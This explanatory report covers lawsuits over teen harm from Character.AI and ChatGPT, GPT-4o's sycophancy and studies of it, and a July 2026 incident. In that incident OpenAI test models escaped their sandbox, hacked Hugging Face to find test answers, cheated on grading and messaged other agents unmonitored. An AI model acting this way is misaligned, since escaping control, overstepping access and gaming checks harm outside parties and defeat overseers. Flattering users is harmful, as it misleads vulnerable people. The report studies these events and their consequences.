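Harmful conversations with a chatbot are private, unlike the images Grok posted publicly on X, and often only the user and the company have a record of them. Some parents learned only after a death what their children had been discussing, and the public learned of it only when those parents sued.

Families have accused Character.AI and OpenAI of similar harm. Character.AI stopped letting under-18s chat freely with its characters, while OpenAI kept its young users and added safeguards to ChatGPT. Character.AI is now bankrupt, and ChatGPT has more users than ever. No court has found that either company caused a death, and suicide rarely has a single cause.

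### The families' lawsuits against Character.AI

Former Google employees Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded Character.AI in November 2021. Its users talk to chatbots called Characters, most of which other users created, and the conversations can last for hours. Investors valued the company at more than $1 billion in March 2023, when it had no revenue, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026). In 2024 the founders returned to Google as part of a $2.7 billion deal.

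In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a Florida lawyer, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February after becoming deeply attached to the company's chatbots. Garcia alleged that Character.AI had no proper safeguards against such a relationship and did not respond adequately when Setzer expressed thoughts of self-harm (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). Other families soon sued as well.

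Character.AI asked the court to dismiss Garcia's case, arguing that the First Amendment protects even "speech allegedly resulting in suicide", according to Futurism's *Did Google Test an Experimental AI on Kids, With Tragic Results?*. A federal judge rejected this defense in 2025. If it had succeeded, families could hardly have sued any developer over what its chatbot wrote. The ruling did not decide whether Character.AI was to blame, but it exposed the company to a trial in which a jury could examine the product's design.

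In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others, from New York, Colorado and Texas, but did not announce the terms. Haley Hinkle of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, welcomed "some small measure of justice" for the families but warned against treating the settlement as an ending, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (2026). The settlement spared the families a long and painful trial, but it also meant that no court would rule in these cases on which safeguards had failed or what a careful company would have done.

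### The end of open-ended chat for teenagers

Character.AI tried milder measures first. In January 2025, reporters found that accounts registered to teenagers could no longer reach bots based on celebrities or popular fiction, according to Futurism's *Character.AI Restricts Minors from Interacting With Bots Based on Real People*. A child could get around this by giving a false age. The company also added a parental tool and notices about time spent on the app.

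On 29 October 2025 Character.AI went much further and announced that under-18s would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then they could chat for at most two hours a day. They could still make videos and stories with the characters. MEXC News' *Character.AI Halts Teen Chats After Tragedies* (2025) reports that the company also planned to check ages with its own software and an outside service.

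Character.AI said banning teen chats was "the right thing to do" given the questions people had raised about teenagers and chatbots. Garcia told an interviewer that the ban came "about three years too late" and that she didn't think the company had acted just out of good citizenship, according to IBTimes UK's *Character.AI Bans Teen Chats with Chatbots*. The timing supports her. A judge had let her case go ahead, the Federal Trade Commission had ordered Character.AI and six other companies in September to explain how they protected minors, and a group of senators had proposed banning AI companions for minors the day before the announcement. Still, removing a core feature was a much larger concession than adding another warning label.

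The change was probably not the main reason Character.AI shrank. Press reports in October 2025 gave it about 20 million monthly users, fewer than a tenth of them registered as under 18. A year later it had roughly 12 million active users, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*. If the two figures are comparable, it had lost 8 million people, and registered minors could account for at most a quarter of them:

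20 million × 0.10 = 2 million

The true number of minors was surely higher, since children lie about their age. Futurism had described them as a large part of the audience. But adults also had reasons to leave. Playtech's *Character.AI a ajuns în faliment, iar cifrele din acte sunt un avertisment* (2026) reports that users had noticed more advertising, new limits on use and changes to the available models.

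Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, blaming "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". The accounts suggest that the cause was high computing costs rather than the punishment for safety shortfalls that AI developers usually escape. According to Playtech, computing cost the company $56.1 million from January to August, or about $7 million a month, while revenue had only reached $5.3 million a month by August. Character.AI would therefore have been losing money even without any lawsuits.

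The lawsuits hurt Character.AI's already weak business. Kentucky sued in January 2026, and Pennsylvania followed in May over a chatbot that allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Character.AI hoped that filing for bankruptcy would let it resolve all the claims against it together. Disney had ordered the company in 2025 to stop using Disney characters without permission, but it still offered $20 million for a license to Character.AI's technology and hired the company's former chief executive.

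### GPT-4o's flattery

OpenAI's difficulties began on 25 April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version praised almost anything, a habit of excessive agreement that researchers call *sycophancy*. Many users found this funny. Users posted examples of the model admiring absurd business plans and, more worryingly, supporting people who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

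In a post on 2 May, OpenAI explained that it had started training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the part of the training that kept flattery in check. Some testers had felt before the release that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because a trial with a small number of users had gone well. The company promised to treat such problems as a reason to block future releases.

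Three days is much shorter than Google's 34-day wait to publish test results, or the two weeks X took to restrict Grok for all users. OpenAI could reverse the update with little effort because it still had the previous version. But that version was agreeable too, so the reversal removed an extreme case of the fault without fixing it. In a 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues tested a GPT-4o version from November 2024, five months before the bad update, and easily found disputes in which it sided with the user although an online community had judged the user to be in the wrong.

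### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, had given him dangerous information and drawn him away from people who could have helped. OpenAI denied responsibility and later told the court that Raine had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

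Both accounts could be true, because a chatbot can repeatedly recommend a crisis line and still continue a conversation it should have stopped. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI also acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. This weakens its defense, because people in serious distress are especially likely to have such conversations.

On 5 September the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathleen Jennings, wrote to OpenAI that the recent deaths were unacceptable and that its safeguards had not worked. British parliamentarians had sent Google a letter a week earlier and got nothing, but Bonta and Jennings had leverage because OpenAI wanted to reorganize its business and either of them could have gone to court to stop it. They let the plan proceed on 28 October, after OpenAI accepted governance conditions that included a safety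 committee with the power to halt releases.

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also named the chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. Florida's attorney general had already begun a criminal inquiry into whether ChatGPT played any part in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. OpenAI denied any connection.

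Eight more states sued OpenAI separately on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust by agreeing with them, and that this led the chatbot to reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and encourage some users to harm themselves or others. They want penalties, damages, the profits OpenAI made from young people it harmed, and changes to ChatGPT, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026).

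The states have an advantage over the families. A bereaved parent has to prove a link between a particular death and a particular conversation, which is very hard. Under consumer protection law, a state can argue that OpenAI misled the public about how safe ChatGPT was. The complaints allege, for example, that the company presented ChatGPT as safe for children under 13. A court could test that claim mainly by comparing OpenAI's marketing with what the company knew.

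Other parts of the suits are only loosely connected to harm to young users. The states also want to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can show that those models share human values. That rule may be sensible, but it belongs with the concerns about runaway models that led California to bring a separate suit in November.

OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and that it would keep strengthening its protections. Its spokesman listed parental controls, reminders to take a break and models suited to the user's age, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). OpenAI had introduced the parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued. In January 2026 it began estimating users' ages to apply stricter settings to minors. In August it released a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, with stronger protections in conversations about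 suicide and sex. Many of the states' examples may predate that version, according to Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*, which cites the Associated Press. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, has questioned whether the new protections work as intended.

### ChatGPT kept growing

None of this visibly reduced the number of people using ChatGPT. The figures below are OpenAI's own, collected by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026).

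| Date | Weekly users | Events since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| End of March 2025 | 500 million | |
| July 2025 | About 700 million | OpenAI releases and withdraws the GPT-4o update |
| October 2025 | 800 million | The Raines sue, and two attorneys general warn OpenAI |
| February 2026 | Over 900 million | OpenAI retires GPT-4o |
| End of August 2026 | Over 1 billion | Florida sues |
| September to October 2026 | 1.2 billion | Eight states sue in mid-October |

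On 2 December OpenAI again reported more than 1.2 billion users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). More than 100 million people were paying, up from about 59 million in February. Subscribers are useful to watch because they get a regular bill and can protest by cancelling.

ChatGPT's growth slowed for most of a year after October 2025, and OpenAI missed its target of a billion users by the end of 2025. Herald Business' *OpenAI reaches 1 billion users* (2026) attributes this to stronger competition from Google and Anthropic. Some people may have switched because of the lawsuits, but the slowdown was not confined to OpenAI. *Are AI's Consumer Applications Hitting a Wall?* (Kantrowitz, 2026) cites data from the analytics firm Apptopia showing that overall daily chatbot use fell in four of the five months to April 2026. ChatGPT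 then added about 200 million weekly users in roughly two months, just after OpenAI removed the message limit for free users. That change is more likely than the court cases to have affected user numbers.

### Why most users had little reason to leave

Most people who use ChatGPT have never had a dangerous conversation with it. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users discussed suicide with ChatGPT, and that 560,000 showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to MEXC News. The first group is a tiny share of the total:

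1.2 million ÷ 800 million = 0.15%

That is about one user in 670. The other 669 use ChatGPT for things like recipes, homework and spreadsheets, and can reasonably conclude that it works well for them. A parent who reads about the Raine case may worry about their own child and still use ChatGPT at work.

The same 0.15% looks very different to a regulator because, if the rate has stayed the same, it now amounts to 1.8 million people a week. OpenAI's estimate doesn't show how many of them ChatGPT harmed. Many were surely in distress before they opened it, and some may have found the conversation comforting or followed its advice to call someone. But a failure that affected only one in a thousand of these users would still reach 1,800 people a week.

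### Experiments on flattery

People will put up with a fault that rarely affects them, but they may actively want a chatbot to flatter them. Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee and colleagues at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon tested how people respond to a flattering chatbot and published the results in *Science* in March 2026.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 leading models flatter people. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts where the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong. The models took the writer's side in 51% of cases, and also endorsed 47% of a set of statements about harmful or dishonest actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

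The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 American adults. In the first two, each person imagined being in one of four such quarrels and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to either approve or disapprove of the person's behavior. Participants then rated themselves and the chatbot, mostly on a scale from 1 to 7.

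| Approving reply compared with disapproving reply | Imagined quarrel (804 people) | Own quarrel, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rating of the answer's quality | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Trust in the chatbot's ability | 6% higher | 8% higher |
| Trust in its honesty and goodwill | 6% higher | 9% higher |
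| Likelihood of using it again for such questions | 13% higher | 13% higher |

Flattery changed people's minds less about their own quarrels than about imagined ones, but it made them want to come back just as much.

Participants often called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair". Users who mistake flattery for an honest opinion aren't making a reasoned judgment when they stay, as they would be if they knew about the flattery and enjoyed it anyway. A warning label may not help much. In the second experiment, people who believed a reply came from an AI trusted it less than people who thought a human had written it, but it influenced them just as strongly.

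An important weakness of the experiments is that Cheng and colleagues told the disapproving chatbot to treat the person's behavior as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the person had done. The real conflicts were deliberately ambiguous, so some people must have been scolded unfairly and had good reason to give the chatbot a low rating. The results show that people prefer approval to condemnation, but not that they prefer flattery to a tactful answer that points out the other side. The experiments included no neutral chatbot because people tended to read neutral replies as approval.

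The participants were also adults discussing fairly minor disputes, and after one conversation they reported what they intended to do. Nobody should run this experiment on a suicidal 15-year-old, so evidence about the worst cases will have to come from sources such as company records and court documents.

Even so, the findings closely fit OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update. Users gave flattering answers a thumbs-up, OpenAI trained the model on their ratings, and the model flattered them more. Here users unintentionally rewarded a shortfall, whereas in the earlier cases they had failed to punish one. A company that simply followed its customers' preferences would have made the problem worse.

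### The protests over GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users were furious. Some described GPT-4o as a friend and its replacement as cold, and they campaigned online to get GPT-4o back. Altman agreed almost immediately, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. The Raines filed their lawsuit over GPT-4o less than three weeks after GPT-5 launched.

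OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026. The company said only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day, but that was roughly 800,000 people, and thousands of them signed petitions against the decision. Users protested the retirement faster and more loudly than they had ever protested a safety failure at OpenAI.

Some of the protesters said the model had helped them through loneliness or illness, others liked it for writing fiction, and anyone can dislike losing a familiar tool without notice. It would therefore be unfair to conclude that they simply wanted flattery. Many seem to have valued the model's warmth, which is different from flattery. Cheng and colleagues separated the two in their first experiment by writing each reply in both a friendly and a machine-like style. Whether a reply approved of people's behavior affected whether they thought they were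 right and were willing to apologize, but its style made no significant difference. A developer could therefore probably make its model more willing to disagree while keeping the friendly tone that people grow attached to.

After an August 2026 update, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model began correcting users when agreeing would mislead them, according to Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6*. ChatGPT passed a billion weekly users that month, so the change evidently did not drive people away in large numbers.

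### Worried people who use AI

Americans are worried about AI, and they use it more and more. In an AP-NORC poll reported in October 2026, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The figures are from the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

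About half of American adults use chatbots, and roughly a quarter do so every day, according to a February 2026 survey reported in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that between April and November 2025 the share of adults who used AI in their private lives every day rose from 14% to 21%, and the share who never used it in their private lives fell from 51% to 38%. Gallup (2026) found that Americans had become less positive about AI after two years of improving attitudes, with the largest decline among young adults.

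The worriers and the users could in theory be different people, but the numbers don't allow a complete separation. In an Ipsos poll cited in RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?*, 63% of American adults said that AI products made them nervous, and 63% said they expected to use AI more. Even if the two groups overlapped as little as possible, about a quarter of adults would be in both:

63% + 63% − 100% = 26%

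Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who took part in the AP-NORC poll, regularly uses AI to create assignments but is deeply concerned about what it does to children. "You've got to protect kids", she said, and she blamed the president for refusing to regulate the companies.

Stewart's worry about AI can be sincere even though she keeps using it. If she stopped, she would have more work to do and no child would be safer, whereas a new law might protect millions of children with little inconvenience to her. So it makes sense for her to keep using AI and demand regulation, just as a driver can sincerely want stricter speed limits and keep driving. In Hirschman's terms, she chooses voice over exit, and she directs it at the government because she doesn't expect the companies to listen.

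CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September survey of 2,051 adults, which found that very few Americans want to stop AI altogether, but they do want it to slow down. Most expect AI to bring medical and scientific advances, but they tend not to trust AI companies to manage it responsibly by themselves. A person with these views has no reason to boycott ChatGPT, but may well vote for someone who promises to regulate it.

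These polls are also about AI in general, so a respondent can think the technology is moving too fast without having heard of Adam Raine or having an opinion about OpenAI's safeguards. To learn whether people knowingly tolerate this shortfall, a pollster would have to describe the lawsuits to ChatGPT users, ask whether they believe the claims, and check a few months later whether they still use ChatGPT.

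### Why only one company gave up its young users

Character.AI had little to lose by ending teenage chat. Its users held very long conversations that were expensive to run, and given the company's revenue, few of them can have paid much. A teenager who chatted for hours every evening without paying probably cost it money. Five families were suing over open-ended conversations with invented companions, so the company could not remove the danger without changing the product. Its cash was also running out, and it could not afford many more lawsuits.

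OpenAI's position was very different. Teenagers use ChatGPT for schoolwork as well as for company, and nearly a third of American teenagers use some chatbot every day. If OpenAI excluded them, it would lose people who may become paying customers for decades, and Google could win them instead. OpenAI also takes in about $10 billion a quarter, so it can pay lawyers to fight dozens of cases and engineers to build a separate product for teenagers.

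OpenAI had reasonable grounds other than money for offering a teenage version instead of banning minors. A ban takes away homework help along with the danger, and a 16-year-old can evade it by claiming to be 18, in which case the chatbot will treat the child as an adult. A teenage version with good safeguards might protect more children than a ban that many of them ignore. This argument depends on the safeguards working, and so far the main assurance that they do comes from OpenAI. The company could publish how often the teenage version fails in long conversations about self-harm, where OpenAI has admitted that its protections were weakest, and let outside researchers repeat the tests.

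Character.AI's decision may also have helped its own users less than it appears. Lonely teenagers who lost a favorite character in November 2025 could switch the same evening to ChatGPT or to one of the many smaller companion apps that no attorney general had yet noticed, though nobody knows how many did.

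## How Hugging Face and OpenAI's customers responded to the July 2026 attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. As a technology company, Hugging Face could investigate the damage itself and publicise it, whereas the families who sued Character.AI and OpenAI had to reconstruct private conversations after a death. Hugging Face criticised OpenAI in public but didn't sue, and OpenAI's sales rose sharply in the same quarter.

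### The attack and who noticed it

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. To measure their full abilities, it had turned off safeguards that customers' versions have, and it ran the models in an isolated environment with no direct internet access. The models escaped and, without being told to attack another company, broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) called them "hyperfocused" on solving it.

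A research model that OpenAI never meant to release was mainly responsible for the attack, though GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, played a smaller part. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the break-in did not improve the models' scores. Most of them had already cheated to get an answer that OpenAI's grading would accept, and they continued because they wrongly inferred that they needed more.

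Hugging Face's own monitoring detected the intrusion. On 16 July, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models and data. It had informed law enforcement but didn't yet know whose AI was responsible.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent leaving messages for other agents and reaching the internet without permission |
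| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, repairs the affected system and later resumes testing |
| 11 and 12 July | The models get into Hugging Face's servers and extend their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly takes responsibility |

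ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026) reports that, according to Reuters' sources, OpenAI did not know what its models had done until Hugging Face published its post. OpenAI wrote that its own security team had discovered the activity. The accounts differ over how OpenAI found out, but in both it found out after Hugging Face had gone public.

OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of many of its models, but not during these tests. It later calculated that this monitoring would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

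By the definitions used earlier, this was a failed safeguard, and OpenAI agreed, writing that the incident "should never have occurred". Critics therefore didn't have to settle an argument about wording first, as they did over Google's late report and California's SB 53. People still disagreed about how much blame OpenAI deserved. Jacobs (2026), in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*, notes that some security researchers attribute the attack to a badly configured test environment. If they are right, OpenAI made a familiar kind of careless mistake and is responsible for fixing it. But if the models' abilities were the main cause, every developer and potential victim has to prepare for similar attacks. OpenAI's account partly supports both views, because the models exploited previously unknown flaws and OpenAI missed warnings for weeks.

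### What Hugging Face asked for and what it got

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, was forgiving at first. He wrote that the company strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*). OpenAI's announcement of 21 July ended with a statement from Delangue thanking OpenAI for its collaboration and arguing that no company could solve AI safety by working in secret.

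Four days later he disclosed that he had met OpenAI's executives and asked them for "radical transparency", meaning the complete record of what the agents had done, so that any researcher could study it. He also asked for $100 million worth of computing power for developers who use Hugging Face to build better defences. Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*, reported on 27 July that OpenAI had agreed to neither request.

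| Request or need | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| The complete record of the agents' actions | Published a technical report, and a summary with extracts from the agents' reasoning and messages; it is not known to have released the full record |
| $100 million of computing power | Held talks, which Delangue described at the end of July as going well; no commitment is publicly known |
| Help with the investigation | Contributed to Hugging Face's own post-mortem |
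| Better defensive tools | Admitted Hugging Face to a program that gives vetted defenders access to its cybersecurity abilities |

Others besides Delangue asked for more information. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called for "far more details", and John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, wanted a detailed transcript. Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, also describes a list of 13 points from Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date.

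OpenAI's technical report came out on 26 August and ran to 37 pages. METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The two documents are far more than Google's critics ever got. However, OpenAI had asked the two organisations to examine only 7 to 13 July, a period that includes the attack but not the warning signs in May or the days afterwards when OpenAI still hadn't noticed it.

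The extracts that OpenAI published show why the full record would be useful. One agent reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was "potentially outside intended scope", then reminded itself of its goal. Another saw what the others were doing, called it "clearly unethical" and refused to join in. The full record would let outsiders count how many agents refused and look for what set them apart, without having to trust OpenAI's selection. OpenAI has a fair reason for caution, since the full record would include working methods for breaking into real companies. It could remove those passages, or show the whole record to a wider group of researchers under a confidentiality agreement.

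The $100 million was not a large sum for OpenAI, which earned about $10 billion in the third quarter:

$10 billion ÷ 92 days ≈ $109 million a day

Delangue was therefore asking for slightly less than one day of OpenAI's revenue. Giving it as computing power would have cost OpenAI even less. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI makes a 70% margin on the computing it sells. If the $100 million referred to the prices customers pay, the cost to OpenAI would have been about $30 million.

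OpenAI also had grounds to refuse to pay. The money would have gone mostly to other developers, so it wasn't really compensation, and Hugging Face hasn't published an estimate of its own losses. Paying would also have set an expectation for the next incident. OpenAI was already spending a good deal on this one, using 3 million hours of processor time to search its records. Experts told Forlini that this time was worth between $4 million and $15 million. That spending isn't a sanction in the sense used here, because no stakeholder imposed it, and some of the computing power may have come out of OpenAI's existing research budget.

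Delangue's criticism became sharper as he learned more. In early August he told Forlini that he was "not really sure" why any leading developer wouldn't constantly monitor its agents, which he called "101 of agent monitoring". He had first asked OpenAI for a favor, but according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, by the time OpenAI's report came out he wanted a law that would make companies publish such records.

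### Why Hugging Face complained but didn't sue

In Hirschman's terms, Hugging Face chose voice (complaining) over exit (leaving). It had little to exit from, because it was not mainly a customer of OpenAI, but it could have stopped cooperating or gone to court. Delangue ruled out a lawsuit in a CNN interview on 31 July, though he also called such attacks illegal and argued that there should be a way to hold the companies responsible, according to Swissinfo's *CEO da Hugging Face pede que OpenAI assuma responsabilidade por ciberataque*.

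Delangue's reasons were partly practical. Hugging Face has about 200 employees, and he told CNN that it had neither the resources nor the wish for long court battles with the largest developers, according to *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026).

Hugging Face also needed information that only OpenAI had. It could reconstruct more than 17,000 actions inside its own systems, but not what the agents had planned or stored elsewhere. It therefore had good reason not to sue, because OpenAI's lawyers would probably have told its engineers to stop talking to Hugging Face. A trial might also have examined Hugging Face's own security, because the models got in through flaws in its software that it has since fixed.

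Delangue may have thought that a lawsuit would not address the main problem. He treated the attack as a problem for the whole industry, and his view gained support when Anthropic and Meta soon reported that their own models had broken into other organisations' systems. His demands also suited his business, since Hugging Face depends on people sharing models openly. The day after he made them public, the chipmaker Nvidia announced an alliance to develop AI security with both open and closed models. Hugging Face joined the alliance, but OpenAI did not.

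The attack does not seem to have done Hugging Face lasting commercial harm. On 3 September Nvidia agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion, including $1 billion to keep its employees, according to Scripps News' *Nvidia to spend billions on Hugging Face*. Investors had valued it at $4.5 billion three years earlier, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia buys AI platform Hugging Face from OpenAI*. Delangue had ruled out suing OpenAI five weeks before the deal was announced. A lawsuit could have been awkward for Nvidia, because OpenAI is a major customer, but nothing suggests that this was his motive.

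Limited damage makes forgiveness easier. If the same models had copied patients' records from a hospital, its managers would have had to answer to regulators and angry patients, and could hardly have just asked for computing power.

Other victims had less public influence. By 28 July OpenAI had found that its models had also used four accounts on four other services during the attack. It contacted the services directly and did not name them in its update. When asked whether there could be more, Sam Altman replied, "There could be, yeah." Hugging Face could press OpenAI in public because it had found the intrusion, published first and had a well-known chief executive. A small firm that learned of a break-in through an email from OpenAI would have had none of those advantages.

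### What security experts told business customers

Companies that bought OpenAI's models faced a different decision. The attack had shown that the models could do serious harm when safeguards failed, and that OpenAI might not notice for a week, but it had not affected OpenAI's customer data or interrupted its products.

Security experts mostly advised companies to strengthen their own controls and keep using AI. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) came out on 27 July, after hundreds of corporate security chiefs had reviewed it. TechTarget's *What CISOs should take from the Hugging Face-OpenAI incident* summarises its three steps:

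- immediately, find the riskiest AI agents, cut their unnecessary permissions and make sure someone can shut them down
- within a month, monitor what agents do and test how quickly systems can recover
- within a quarter, make a named person responsible for AI systems and rehearse an incident

Some experts recommended precautions that don't involve changing supplier. Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told TechTarget that "guardrails are etiquette, and access control is law". He meant that a company shouldn't rely on a developer to make a model behave when it can restrict what the model can reach. In ITPro's *After OpenAI-Hugging Face, how do IT leaders need to change* (2026), the consultant Jeff Watkins recommended treating agents as privileged workers who could become insider threats.

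Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, took up the same idea in October. He argued, The Next Web reported, that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make a mistake or fall under an attacker's control, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task. Microsoft invests in OpenAI and sells products built on its models, so Nadella was unlikely to tell customers to stop buying them. Still, customers who follow his advice have to do more than trust the developer.

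The advice is incomplete but sound, because a control that limits what an agent can reach works on any developer's model. Changing supplier would have offered much weaker protection, since OpenAI's closest rivals had reported similar incidents. A bank that cancelled its contract with OpenAI would also have remained just as exposed to an attack by an escaped model, like the one on Hugging Face, because the models did not choose their target based on who was a customer.

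OpenAI's own tests gave customers another reason to stay. In an evaluation it designed after the attack, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to break into other systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and software. Customers could conclude that the product was much safer than the models in the test. But the comparison is OpenAI's own, and a company that writes its own instructions for an agent and gives it wide permissions may not get the same benefit.

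However, customers who follow this advice have to pay for OpenAI's shortfall themselves, by buying monitoring, hiring staff and running rehearsals. Some of the people giving the advice sell these services. Chris Cagnazzi of Presidio, a technology reseller, told Alspach that such events bring in clients who feel they have to act at once, and called the opportunity "tremendous". An analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen told investors on 22 July that AI was increasing demand for cybersecurity.

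OpenAI hoped to benefit from that demand as well. Its president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that the attack highlighted how good the company's models were at cybersecurity, and that defenders should have these abilities too, according to Fortune's *OpenAI president says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face indicative* (2026). This was partly a sales pitch, but defenders do need strong tools. The attack had revealed strong capabilities along with weak safeguards, and some buyers wanted those capabilities, so the safety shortfall could attract customers as well as repel them.

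### Several suppliers and less insurance

A company can reduce its dependence on OpenAI without leaving it. Before the attack, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 technology chiefs at large companies, and The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast* reports the results. Of the companies, 78% used OpenAI's models, but 81% used three or more model families, up from 68% less than a year earlier. Andreessen Horowitz invests in OpenAI, so the findings favorable to OpenAI call for some caution.

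These companies had diversified mostly because some models write better software and others make better chatbots. Safety probably had little to do with it. Still, having three suppliers makes it easier to punish one, because a company that already runs Claude and Gemini can move a project to either without signing a new contract or announcing the change.

A gradual shift of this kind would be very hard to see in OpenAI's accounts. The companies surveyed spent an average of about $7 million on language models in 2025 and expected to spend $11.6 million in 2026. They also expected OpenAI's share to fall from 56% to 53%. Applying those shares to the average company gives:

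$7 million × 0.56 ≈ $3.9 million

$11.6 million × 0.53 ≈ $6.1 million

OpenAI would receive over 50% more from each company despite losing share. Even if customers had responded to the attack by cutting its share to 45%, it would have received about $5.2 million from each, a third more than the year before.

Insurers can also charge companies more for taking bigger risks, which can push them towards safer suppliers. But in November 2025 the Financial Times reported that the insurers AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from certain business policies. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusion. The requests came eight months before the attack, so the insurers were responding to general uncertainty about AI, not to OpenAI's conduct.

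An insurance exclusion gives a company a reason to be careful, because it will have to pay for any excluded damage itself. It does little to reward safer developers, though, since it normally applies whichever model the company uses. A premium based on the developer's safety record would reward them more, but to set one, an insurer would need reliable figures on how often each developer's models cause losses. Nobody has those figures yet because there are so few known incidents.

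### What OpenAI's revenue shows

OpenAI's revenue rose by about 50% in the third quarter, to $10 billion, according to Expansión. That implies about $6.7 billion in the period before:

$10 billion ÷ 1.5 ≈ $6.7 billion

The comparison is almost certainly with the second quarter of 2026, because OpenAI was earning much less than that a year earlier. So the three months that began with the attack were the company's best quarter yet.

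OpenAI's annualised revenue then stopped growing. It was $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times (2026). OpenAI calculates this figure from its active subscriptions and a yearly projection of recent use. The November figure was nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook for the quarter, which implies an outlook of a little over $60 billion. People familiar with the matter blamed the slowdown largely on the disappointing reception of GPT-6.2.

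| 2026 | OpenAI's revenue | Events |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter | About $6.7 billion | |
| Third quarter | About $10 billion | The attack in July, and the popular GPT-6 in September |
| End of September | Close to $50 billion, annualised | |
| End of November | $50 billion, annualised | GPT-6.2 in mid-November |

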